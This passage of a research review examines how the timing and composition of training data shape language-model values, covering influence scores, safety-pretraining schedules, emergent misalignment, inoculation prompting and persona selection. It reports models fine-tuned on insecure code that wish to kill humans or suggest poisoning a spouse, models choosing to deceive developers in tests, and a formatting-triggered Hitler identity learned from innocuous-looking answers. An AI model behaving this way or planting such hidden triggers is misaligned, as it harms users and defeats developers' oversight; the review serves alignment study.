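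embedding of z = η∇L(z) − η × (sum over all later examples x of [∇L(x) · ∇L(z)] × embedding of x)

The calculation works backwards from the last training step, where there are no later examples to sum over. An earlier example's influence starts as the effect of its own step and is reduced for every later example whose gradient overlaps with its own. Wang and colleagues describe an early text about quantum computing, which keeps most of its influence if few similar texts follow but matters less if many do, because they could teach the model the same things.

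The one-parameter model behaves the same way. If a 4 is followed by two examples that do not affect θ, then θ stays at 2, and removing the 4 lowers it by 2. If two more 4s follow instead, θ moves to 2, 3 and 3.5, and removing the first 4 lowers the final value by only 0.5. This is redundancy over time. It differs from forgetting because the model still has what the first example taught. Later examples that teach the opposite also shrink an earlier influence, as the 0 did in the two-step example. Later texts could therefore reduce the influence of an early text about how an assistant should treat its users, whether they agree with it or contradict it.

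Wang and colleagues checked the scores on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, removing one example at a time and retraining with the same batches in the same order. For one type of network, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.82 when they removed an example from only the last pass through the data, and 0.68 when they removed it from every pass. In a similar test on another network, the predictions from influence functions had almost no correlation with the actual effects.

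These networks used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the formula assumes. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with actual retraining:

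| Model trained with AdamW | Rank correlation, SGD formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover three learning rates, or step sizes. Both formulas did worst at the highest rate, because larger steps make a first-order approximation less accurate. In tests on digit networks, Deng and colleagues also found that errors build up over the steps that follow an example, so scores are least reliable for the examples the model trained on first.

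### Three phases of influence in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used their method to see which parts of pretraining matter most. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1 percent of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then scored each batch by its influence on the final model's loss on held-out text from the same collection. The scores fell into three phases:

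- **A brief start with very high influence.** The loss falls quickly and the gradients are large. Later gradients are much smaller, so later steps do little to cancel these early movements.
- **A long stretch with low influence.** The gradients are now of similar size from step to step, and each batch still has a great deal of training after it, which reduces its influence.
- **A gradual rise towards the end.** Later batches have fewer steps after them, so more of their influence survives.

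The researchers divided each score by the learning rate at that step. The learning rate rose during the first 2,000 steps and later declined, so the scores overstate the actual effects at the very start and very end. The evidence for the first phase also depends on the scores that Deng and colleagues found least reliable, and on an SGD formula applied to a model trained with AdamW.

A separate experiment supports the finding without relying on the scores. At each step, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many examples as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a held-out batch. Selecting examples this way throughout training improved the model. Selecting them only during the first phase, less than 4 percent of training, gave about half of that improvement, and selecting them in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96 percent of it. According to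 the paper, the model went through the whole dataset under every strategy, which would mean the gains came from changing when it saw each example.

The three phases are not universal. They also appeared when the researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch, but the final rise was absent when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile. The rise returned when the model made three passes over a much smaller dataset, probably because it began to overfit. Fine-tuning and midtraining also start from a pretrained model, so developers cannot assume that the last examples in those stages will have the most influence.

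Timing can even outweigh content in an influence ranking. Wang and colleagues took a passage about a military video game from GPT-2's training data and measured which training examples most influenced the model's prediction of it. After one pass through the data, a passage about the history of war scored higher than the video-game passage itself, which the model had seen during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third passes, the video-game passage ranked first.

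### Influence that changes sign

In the cases above, timing changes the size of an example's influence but not its direction. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that the direction can change too. They argue that this happens because neural networks learn in stages, and an example that helps with one stage may hinder the next.

In one demonstration, a small network learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. During the first stage, training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, and hinders it in learning about the pine. Once the network begins to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hinders it in learning about the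 sparrow.

Lee and colleagues tested these effects by retraining the network without the dog and tracking its loss on the other items over time. They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to what the network learned about the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. A single score for the dog's influence on the cat would have to combine these two opposite effects.

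The theory behind this uses a different kind of influence score. Instead of one set of parameters, it considers a cloud of parameter settings near the current model, weighted towards those that fit the data well. Giving example i more weight shifts the cloud towards settings with a low loss on i. If the loss on j also tends to be low there, the shift helps with j. The effect therefore depends on the covariance of the two losses across the cloud, and it can be calculated without inverting a Hessian. When the model is moving from one stage to the next, part of the cloud belongs to each stage, and the covariance splits into two parts:

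covariance = average covariance within the stages + p(1 − p) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

Here p is the share of the cloud in the new stage, and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in average loss on i and j from the old stage to the new one. Suppose the new stage lowers the loss on i by 2 and on j by 3. The second part is about 0.06 when p is 0.01 and 1.5 when p is 0.5, so influence peaks in the middle of the transition. If the new stage instead raises the loss on j by 3, the second part falls to −1.5 at p = 0.5, and an example that had been mildly helpful would become harmful.

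The theory describes an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary training is not yet established. But they found similar patterns in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets helped the model learn about each other, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

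Their strongest evidence from language models concerns induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If a text contains "Marta Lindqvist" and later "Marta", a model that has learned induction will expect "Lindqvist". Attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in a text, carry out this copying. Lee and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter model from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order. In each copy, they multiplied the loss on tokens that continue such patterns by four, for 500 steps only. The copies differed in when those 500 steps came:

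- In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed induction or prevented the model from learning it properly.
- From step 2,000 to 2,500, it made little difference to when the ability appeared.
- From step 4,000 or 5,000, it sped up learning considerably. The relevant heads formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 without any extra weight.

Emphasizing the same kind of data therefore helped or hurt depending on the timing. The exact steps might differ with another starting point or a larger model, and copying a surname is very different from having a value. If models also acquire personas in stages, text about how an assistant behaves could have opposite effects early and late in training, but these experiments do not test that.

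A single score per example doesn't show when the example had its effect. Lee and colleagues warn that methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's contributions over a training run, may let early and late effects cancel. An example that helped a lot at one stage and hurt as much at another could score close to zero. Even if a model sees each document only once, effects can also cancel when researchers add up the scores for a category of text, such as stories about loyal robots.

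Trajectory-specific scores avoid some of this by tying each score to one step, but they only predict the effect of deleting the example from that step. Developers may want to know the effect of moving it. In the two-step example, removing a 4 from first place changes the final θ by −1, but moving it to last place raises the final θ from 1 to 2. The effect of moving it can't be worked out from the effect of removing it alone, so measuring it takes experiments that change the order, such as those that move safety or persona data within pretraining.

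### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, which developers often use in post-training, removing an example can change the later examples, unlike in the cases discussed so far. The model writes answers, a person or program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model, which earlier attribution methods did not take into account.

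*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened if a model had not learned from one of its answers. In a replay, the changed model trains on the later answers that the original model wrote. In the other version, it writes its own later answers and trains on those. The two give the same result for a fixed dataset but can differ in reinforcement learning.

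Suppose that during training the model receives a reward for an honest but long answer. Learning from this answer directly lowers the model's final rate of flattery by 1 percentage point. It also raises the probability that the next answer is long from 50 to 60 percent. Long answers happen to earn their rewards through flattery, so the final rate is 40 percent if the next answer is long and 20 percent if it is short.

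| Situation | Chance of a long answer next | Final flattery if long | Final flattery if short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 60% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Honest answer removed, replay | 60% | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| Honest answer removed, new answers | 50% | 41% | 21% | 31% |

In the replay, the honest answer appears to have reduced flattery, but its full effect was to increase it. These numbers are invented, but Rege proves that the two measures can have opposite signs even in a very simple learner that makes only two choices. For a small change in the weight of one answer, the difference between them is a single extra term:

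full influence = average replay influence + sum over possible later data of (change in their probability × final outcome)

Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replaying can recover the extra term. Even if researchers knew how likely every possible continuation was in the original run, and how the changed model would turn out after each one, they would not know how the change would affect which continuation occurs. They can, however, estimate the full effect by reweighting the recorded data if the model influences its later data only through its own choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the changed model does nothing that the original had no chance of doing. Training on a fixed set of questions with a fixed grader plausibly meets these conditions. Training on conversations with users may not, because users can change what they ask in response to the model.

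The extra term may often be small. Rege shows that the gap between the two measures shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps some chance of making each choice. Liu, Tang and colleagues (*RL-IF*, 2026) tested how much the term matters on two simulated walking robots. They predicted the effects of removing training data over two rounds, with the retrained robots collecting new data in the second. The predictions' rank correlations with the actual effects were 0.192 and 0.218 when they included an estimate of how the removal would change the new data, and 0.191 and 0.218 when they did not.

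Those correlations are low, so most of the variation in the actual effects is unexplained either way. A changed model also has little opportunity to alter its own training in only two rounds. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect on later data may not be small in every setting.

Following an influence through later updates mattered more. TracIn, which does not do this, reached only 0.055 and 0.138 on the same tests. Liu and colleagues found that some actions in a simulated moon landing looked harmful when judged by the next update but were beneficial over several rounds. They also applied their scores to a tendency closer to a value, training the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. Removing the samples with the most harmful long-range scores made this training more than three times as fast on average as the standard procedure, and more than twice as fast as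 filtering with the short-range scores from *A Snapshot of Influence*. The long-range scores sped up training even though they left out the model's effect on its own later data.

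## Experiments on the order and timing of training data

The most direct test of whether timing matters is to move data to a different point in training and train again. Isolating the effect of timing is hard, because introducing data earlier often means training on more of it. Even if the amount stays the same, moving the data changes the learning rate used on it and the training that follows it.

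### The same examples in a different order

The largest reported effect of order comes from a toy problem. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. Every network saw the same 300,000 sums, about 0.3 percent of all possible ones, over and over. Only the order within each pass differed:

| Order of the sums | Accuracy on new sums |
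|---|---|
| Sorted in strides of 99, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by answer, the same in every pass | 0.01% after 5,000 passes (chance level) |

The strided order also affected the network's solution. The network learned to represent numbers as a set of waves, and the main frequency was 101 (9,973 divided by 99, rounded). No single sum contains that information. The same frequency emerged with all six random seeds, though each seed also drew a different set of sums.

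LeDoux's experiment is good evidence that order can affect what a network learns, but we can infer little from it about language models. LeDoux ran the freshly shuffled baseline with only one seed. Repeating an order also keeps the same sums together in each batch, so the experiment does not separate the effect of order from that of grouping. With a much smaller divisor and a training set covering 26.5 percent of the possible sums, fresh shuffling worked too, and the fixed orders were only about 20 percent faster. The large effect required very sparse data and hundreds of identical passes, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining data only once.

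In ordinary pretraining, order seems to matter much less. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same passages, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They call the effects on grammar tests "sparse and sometimes negative". Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not help the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of the advantage.

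This design holds the amount of data constant, but it cannot show why an order helps. Sorting by word frequency also put computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late, so the effects could come from the order of topics instead of the difficulty of the words.

Shuffling the data differently appears to matter even less than sorting it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs that differed only in shuffle order. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage of training were broadly the same across runs.

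A sorted dataset can also seem to help because the model has not yet reached the worst text. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained models with 500 million parameters on text sorted from easy to hard, and some runs peaked before the end. They then trained again on a shuffled version of the data from before the peak. The shuffled data gave better results than the random baseline but worse than the same data in sorted order. Part of the gain therefore came from leaving out the hardest text, and part from the order itself.

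### How the learning rate changes the best position

Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while developers usually lower it towards the end of training. This difference can affect which position in training is best for the data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. They then measured each model's loss on new text of that kind.

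In one version, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The code worked best when placed shortly before the drop, not at the end of training. After the drop, the model learned little from the code because each step barely changed the parameters. Text from much earlier had less effect because more training followed it. Bergsma and colleagues could find the best position by measuring the finished model's loss on its own training batches. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tested, the code worked best at the position where this loss was lowest.

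*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the better order for training data can reverse when the learning rate schedule changes. The researchers took a model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. They either saved all the mathematics for the end or started it earlier, mixed with web text. Starting earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. Both orders used the same amount of mathematics in each comparison, and the reversal held for two model architectures and several shares of mathematics. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the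 end.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a less controlled test. Adding more curated text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually throughout. An experiment that compares early and late data about values therefore also compares learning rates, unless the researchers keep the rate constant.

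### Starting safety data at different points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Training began with safe text only. From a chosen point onwards, they added material based on harmful web text, which they had changed in several ways:

- A language model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger.
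- The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.
- In some models, harmful text also contained a special marker at random positions, so that the model would learn to expect the marker in harmful text.

The additions started after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. A fourth model, labelled 100 percent, saw only safe text throughout.

Sam and colleagues then generated answers in two ways. In ordinary decoding, the model samples each token from its ten most likely candidates. SafeBeam, the safety-aware method, develops ten possible answers side by side and discards those in which the model gives the marker a high probability of coming next. The safest starting points were as follows:

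| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Against text strings optimised to break refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The experiment includes fine-tuning on mathematics because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Under ordinary decoding, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe after pretraining. Starting earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart using the model's internal activations, and slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under ordinary decoding. Average scores on general benchmarks were 37.2 percent for the 0 percent start, 36.7 for 20 percent, 35.6 for 60 percent and 36.1 for safe text only.

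The experiment does not isolate timing, because a later start also means fewer intervention tokens. If the tokens are added at a steady rate, starting at 20 percent gives a model 80 percent as many as starting at 0 percent, and starting at 60 percent gives it 40 percent as many. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that models with more intervention tokens were not consistently safer. They take this as a sign that timing matters apart from quantity.

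That argument works only if more intervention data would otherwise always help. If timing made no difference and the ideal amount were 60 percent of the maximum, the 20 and 60 percent starts would beat both extremes, as they did under ordinary decoding. Comparing the 60 percent start with a model that received the same amount of intervention data spread evenly over training would help separate the two explanations.

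The SafeBeam results have a similar problem. Models that started earlier saw more markers, so they may simply have had more practice at predicting them. But more practice does not explain why models that started later did better against optimised attacks. The results do show that the best schedule depends on how developers generate answers, since both columns of the table test the same trained models. A score for a document's effect on safety under ordinary decoding may therefore not hold under SafeBeam.

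### A little late or a lot throughout

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and behaves well. They then gave their models thousands of questions, each with two possible actions, and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one.

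The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One model trained on the synthetic documents throughout both stages, for a total of 5.5 billion synthetic tokens. Another trained on only the 0.5 billion synthetic tokens that fell within midtraining. A third trained on 0.5 billion synthetic tokens in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data.

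Before post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout training chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of the main set of questions, compared with 45 percent for a model without them. Introducing a smaller amount of the documents later lowered this rate even more. After identical post-training, the ranking reversed, but the difference was small, with rates of 13.2 percent for the model that saw the documents throughout and 15.2 percent for the one that saw them in a short extra stage.

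So a tenth of the material, given late, had nearly the same effect as the full amount. This doesn't show that a late document has ten times the effect of an early one, because the first half-billion tokens might produce most of the effect whenever they arrive, and no model received only that amount early. The model with documents throughout training also received the same half-billion tokens in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, so comparing the two measures what 5 billion earlier tokens add to the late ones, not the effect of early documents alone.

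The two-point difference that Tice and colleagues found could also be due to chance, because pretraining was too expensive to repeat with several seeds. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such comparisons. Two orders of post-training stages produced clearly different models, and the gap was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread between runs of one order. The researchers still declined to name order as the cause, because they had only one run per order. By that standard, the two-point difference is too small to favour either schedule.

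Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents in which AI systems behave badly. Spreading these documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent before post-training. After post-training, however, that model chose misaligned actions less often than the one without added documents. When the documents came only late in training, the increase could survive post-training. Similar documents therefore had opposite effects on the finished models, although here too the amount changed along with the timing.

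### The same reflections early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of how the timing of training data affects learned values. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for an assistant to follow, and had a language model write first-person reflections on web documents in light of it. They inserted each reflection, 53 tokens long on average, at a random point in its document. About a tenth of documents received one, but the reflections made up only 0.55 percent of training tokens.

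The early model's training data included the reflections throughout. The late model was first trained on the same documents without them. In midtraining, it was trained on the annotated documents, but the loss was computed only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from exactly the same tokens, and both went through the same post-training.

In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the early reflections did much more for values:

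- In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The late model did no better than a model without reflections.
- On a hard set of questions about the constitution, the early model scored about 14 points higher.
- The early model's choices put truthfulness and justice first. The late model put learning and creativity first, as did the models without reflections.

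The late model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the early model. Another model, which saw every reflection both early and late, had the early model's advantage on values and the late model's resistance to jailbreaks. These results suggest that "alignment" covers several behaviours, which may be best taught at different times.

The advantage of early reflections also grew with scale. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, it was only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard questions. The early advantage on values persisted after further training on chemistry texts, although every model's values weakened. Resistance to jailbreaks was less durable, and on one test the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing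 in 5 percent safety data prevented most of the damage.

Matching the tokens removes the main weakness of the other two studies, but the early and late models still differed in more than timing. The late reflections came close together during the final stage, when the learning rate was falling. The late model also learned them without learning from the surrounding documents at the same time. In a small-scale test, Minder and colleagues kept the early reflections but stopped the model from learning from the harmful documents around them. The model's score on the constitution questions fell close to that of a model without reflections. This test did not fully reproduce the late model's training, because the late model had learned from those documents earlier. But some of the early advantage may come from learning a document and its reflection together, and not from learning the reflection early.

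### Where the results conflict

The clearest conflict is between Tice and colleagues, who found that adding documents late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and Minder and colleagues, who found that adding reflections late had no effect on choices in dilemmas. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the advantage of early reflections grew with model size in Minder and colleagues' study, and Tice and colleagues used even larger models.

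Post-training is a more plausible explanation. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, early reflections improved choices in dilemmas only when the post-training answers resembled the reflections. Tice and colleagues used a standard post-training dataset not designed to match their documents. If early exposure needs such a match to have its full effect, their experiments would have understated its advantage.

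Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of midtraining, which may also have favoured late data, whereas Minder and colleagues added the late reflections while the rate was falling. Most of Tice and colleagues' test questions used scenarios that their generated documents covered, and late training may be enough to teach behaviour in familiar scenarios. Minder and colleagues instead tested on dilemmas that their reflections had not targeted.

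*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialised data "as early in training as possible", but it studied knowledge of a particular field rather than values. All three studies of values introduced value-related data early and then kept training on it, so they cannot show whether the effects of early exposure would last without later reinforcement.

### What timing means for a document's score

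A datamodel whose only input is which texts were in the training data must make the same prediction for Minder and colleagues' early and late models, because both learned from the same tokens. The models' rates of risky choices differ by about 19 points, so the prediction must be wrong by at least about 9.5 points for one of them. Adding terms for pairs or larger groups of documents would not help, because the same groups are present in both models' training data.

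Researchers could give a document one score for its use in pretraining and another for its use in midtraining. Those scores would still depend on the learning-rate schedule, as the experiments with mathematics show, and on the post-training that follows. Post-training may matter most for values. The documents about badly behaved AI that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training made the model worse when it was judged before post-training, but appeared to make it better when it was judged afterwards.

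A low score is just as easy to misread. A developer who studied only Minder and colleagues' late model would find that the reflections, taken together, had not improved its choices in dilemmas, and might discard them as useless for teaching values. But the same reflections had a large effect when they appeared throughout training.

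## Values as products of the dataset's composition

A document's effect on a model depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on when the document appears in training. In the examples of redundancy and complementarity, the effect depended on particular other documents, such as a copy, but it can also depend on properties of the whole dataset. Three of these properties matter for values: the proportion of documents that show a given kind of conduct, the diversity of those documents, and how consistently the conduct appears in a given kind of context.

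How much one document changes a proportion depends on the other documents in the dataset. If a share p of n documents shows some conduct, adding another that does raises the share by (1 − p)/(n + 1). In a set of 100, that is 0.89 percentage points if 10 documents already show the conduct and 0.10 points if 90 do. A document's contribution to diversity also depends on the others, because it adds diversity only if it differs from them.

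To learn a link between context and behavior, a model needs at least two kinds of document. Suppose that in the training data, an assistant's answers are harmful whenever the user asks for code and harmless otherwise. Without the harmless answers, the data would fit an assistant that is always harmful just as well as one that is harmful only when it writes code.

Like the interactions described earlier, this dependence matters little for small changes to a large dataset but can matter greatly when the mixture changes substantially.

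Early evidence that composition matters came from studies of in-context learning, which is a capability rather than a value. It is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) trained small networks on sequences of images and labels. The ability emerged when the data were bursty, meaning that an item tended to recur in clusters, and when they contained many rare classes. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) varied the number of distinct regression problems in the training data. The model could solve new problems only when that number exceeded a threshold. Although a single sequence can be bursty, having many rare classes or diverse tasks is a property of a set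 of examples.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The central case for values is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for its wish, it responded with a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When they told it they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

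As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports, 20 percent of the answers to a selected group of questions were misaligned, and 5.9 percent of the answers to a larger group. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the variations that Betley and colleagues tried:

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's code | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
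|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Flawed | Strong |
| Secure | The same tasks | Sound | None |
| Educational | Asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | None |
| Insecure, only 500 distinct examples | Ordinary coding task | Flawed | Little |

The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code does not always have this effect. The educational set has the same answers as the insecure set, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it.

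But every example in the educational set also has a rewritten request. A method that scores whole examples could give each insecure example a positive score and each educational one zero, and the sums would fit both results. The comparison therefore shows that an answer's effect depends on the request it follows, but does not by itself show that an example's effect depends on the other examples.

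The comparison between 500 and 6,000 distinct examples comes closer to showing that influence is non-additive. Betley and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so the model with fewer examples saw each one more often. If every exposure had a fixed effect, the two models would have been equally misaligned. But ordinary redundancy could explain the difference in misalignment, because a model learns little from further passes over an example it has already memorised.

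Examples of harmful conduct are also not interchangeable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied training data attribution to emergent misalignment and found that models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

Later studies found emergent misalignment in many settings, but not all. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. But Betley and colleagues found none in the smaller GPT-4o mini unless they asked it for code, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work in which insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B. The form of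 the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped significantly when requests for advice were rewritten as coding tasks with the same content, or the reverse.

### What a dataset implies about its author

Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational set was harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have written its answers. Giving a teacher flawed code for a class is helpful, but an assistant that slips the same code to an unsuspecting user is incompetent or malicious. On this view, the effect of the data depends on the kind of author that would best explain the answers.

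Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tune the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model used capitals but still answered new questions in English. They argue that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

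The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, on answers that cheat on a stated test, and on a third dataset that contains nothing harmful. In that dataset, the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it without the prompt still produced some misalignment. A control prompt for the insecure code, worded like an effective one but with no mention of errors, did not work.

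Most of these experiments change every example, as the educational control does, but two provide evidence about composition. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained a model on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, and it then answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When they added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. The French examples had not changed, but they had more effect because the Spanish ones no longer counteracted them.

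In the second experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers under the prompt "You are Bob". The prompt suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction would have. The corresponding prompt for Alice had a weaker effect. The Bob prompt worked only because of what the model had already learned about the name, so the second dataset's effect depended on the first.

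In a 2025 study on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues got models to infer an author from much weaker evidence. In one dataset, the user asks the assistant to name birds, and the answers are 208 now-obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 took on the manner of the 19th century in general. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

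Another dataset combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Hardly anyone other than Hitler would fit all 90 answers, though each one fits millions of people. The 90 questions also share an unusual formatting instruction. When Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, included that instruction and asked the trained models their name, 31 percent of the answers contained "Hitler". The models plausibly learned this identity from the answers as a set, because a reader who examined them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

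Dubiński and colleagues also found that the educational dataset was less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent. So at least in GPT-4.1, the educational requests had mostly confined misaligned answers to an educational context rather than preventing them.

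Inoculation had a similar side effect. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt could become misaligned again when given innocent prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code. An explanation based only on what the training answers imply about their author would not predict this.

### Selecting a character

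The persona account extends the idea of an implied author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. Further fine-tuning shifts the model towards the character that best explains the new data, so the model also takes on that character's other traits. On this account, a model trained on covertly harmful code also gives harmful advice about husbands because the two kinds of conduct go together in the pretraining data.

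In their study of early and late reflections, Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The same speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, so how they behave depends on both persona and situation.

A small calculation shows how proportions enter. Suppose that only two characters could have written a set of coding answers. The malicious one writes insecure code 90 percent of the time and the careless one 60 percent of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds in favour of malice by 90/60 = 1.5, and each secure answer multiplies them by 10/40 = 0.25. The logarithms of these factors add up, giving

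log-odds of malice = starting log-odds + 0.41 × (insecure answers) − 1.39 × (secure answers)

The evidence is balanced when about 77 percent of the answers are insecure. From even starting odds, 100 answers of which 70 are insecure favour the careless author by more than 500,000 to 1. If 85 are insecure, they favour the malicious author by more than 800,000 to 1. Each answer adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so influence is additive on that scale. But removing any single answer from either set changes conduct almost not at all, while changing the proportion of insecure answers can replace one character with the other. Real models change much more gradually than this ideal reasoner.

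The calculation also shows that the persona account does not require interactions on every scale, but they appear once there are more than two candidate characters. If a third character is malicious only when writing code, harmless conversation is evidence against the generally malicious character but not against the third. The effect of the harmless data therefore depends on whether the dataset also contains harmful code.

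Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each tied to a recognisable kind of text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They built the autoencoder from the model's activations on pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They compared the features' average activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
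3. They added each feature to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether misalignment fell.

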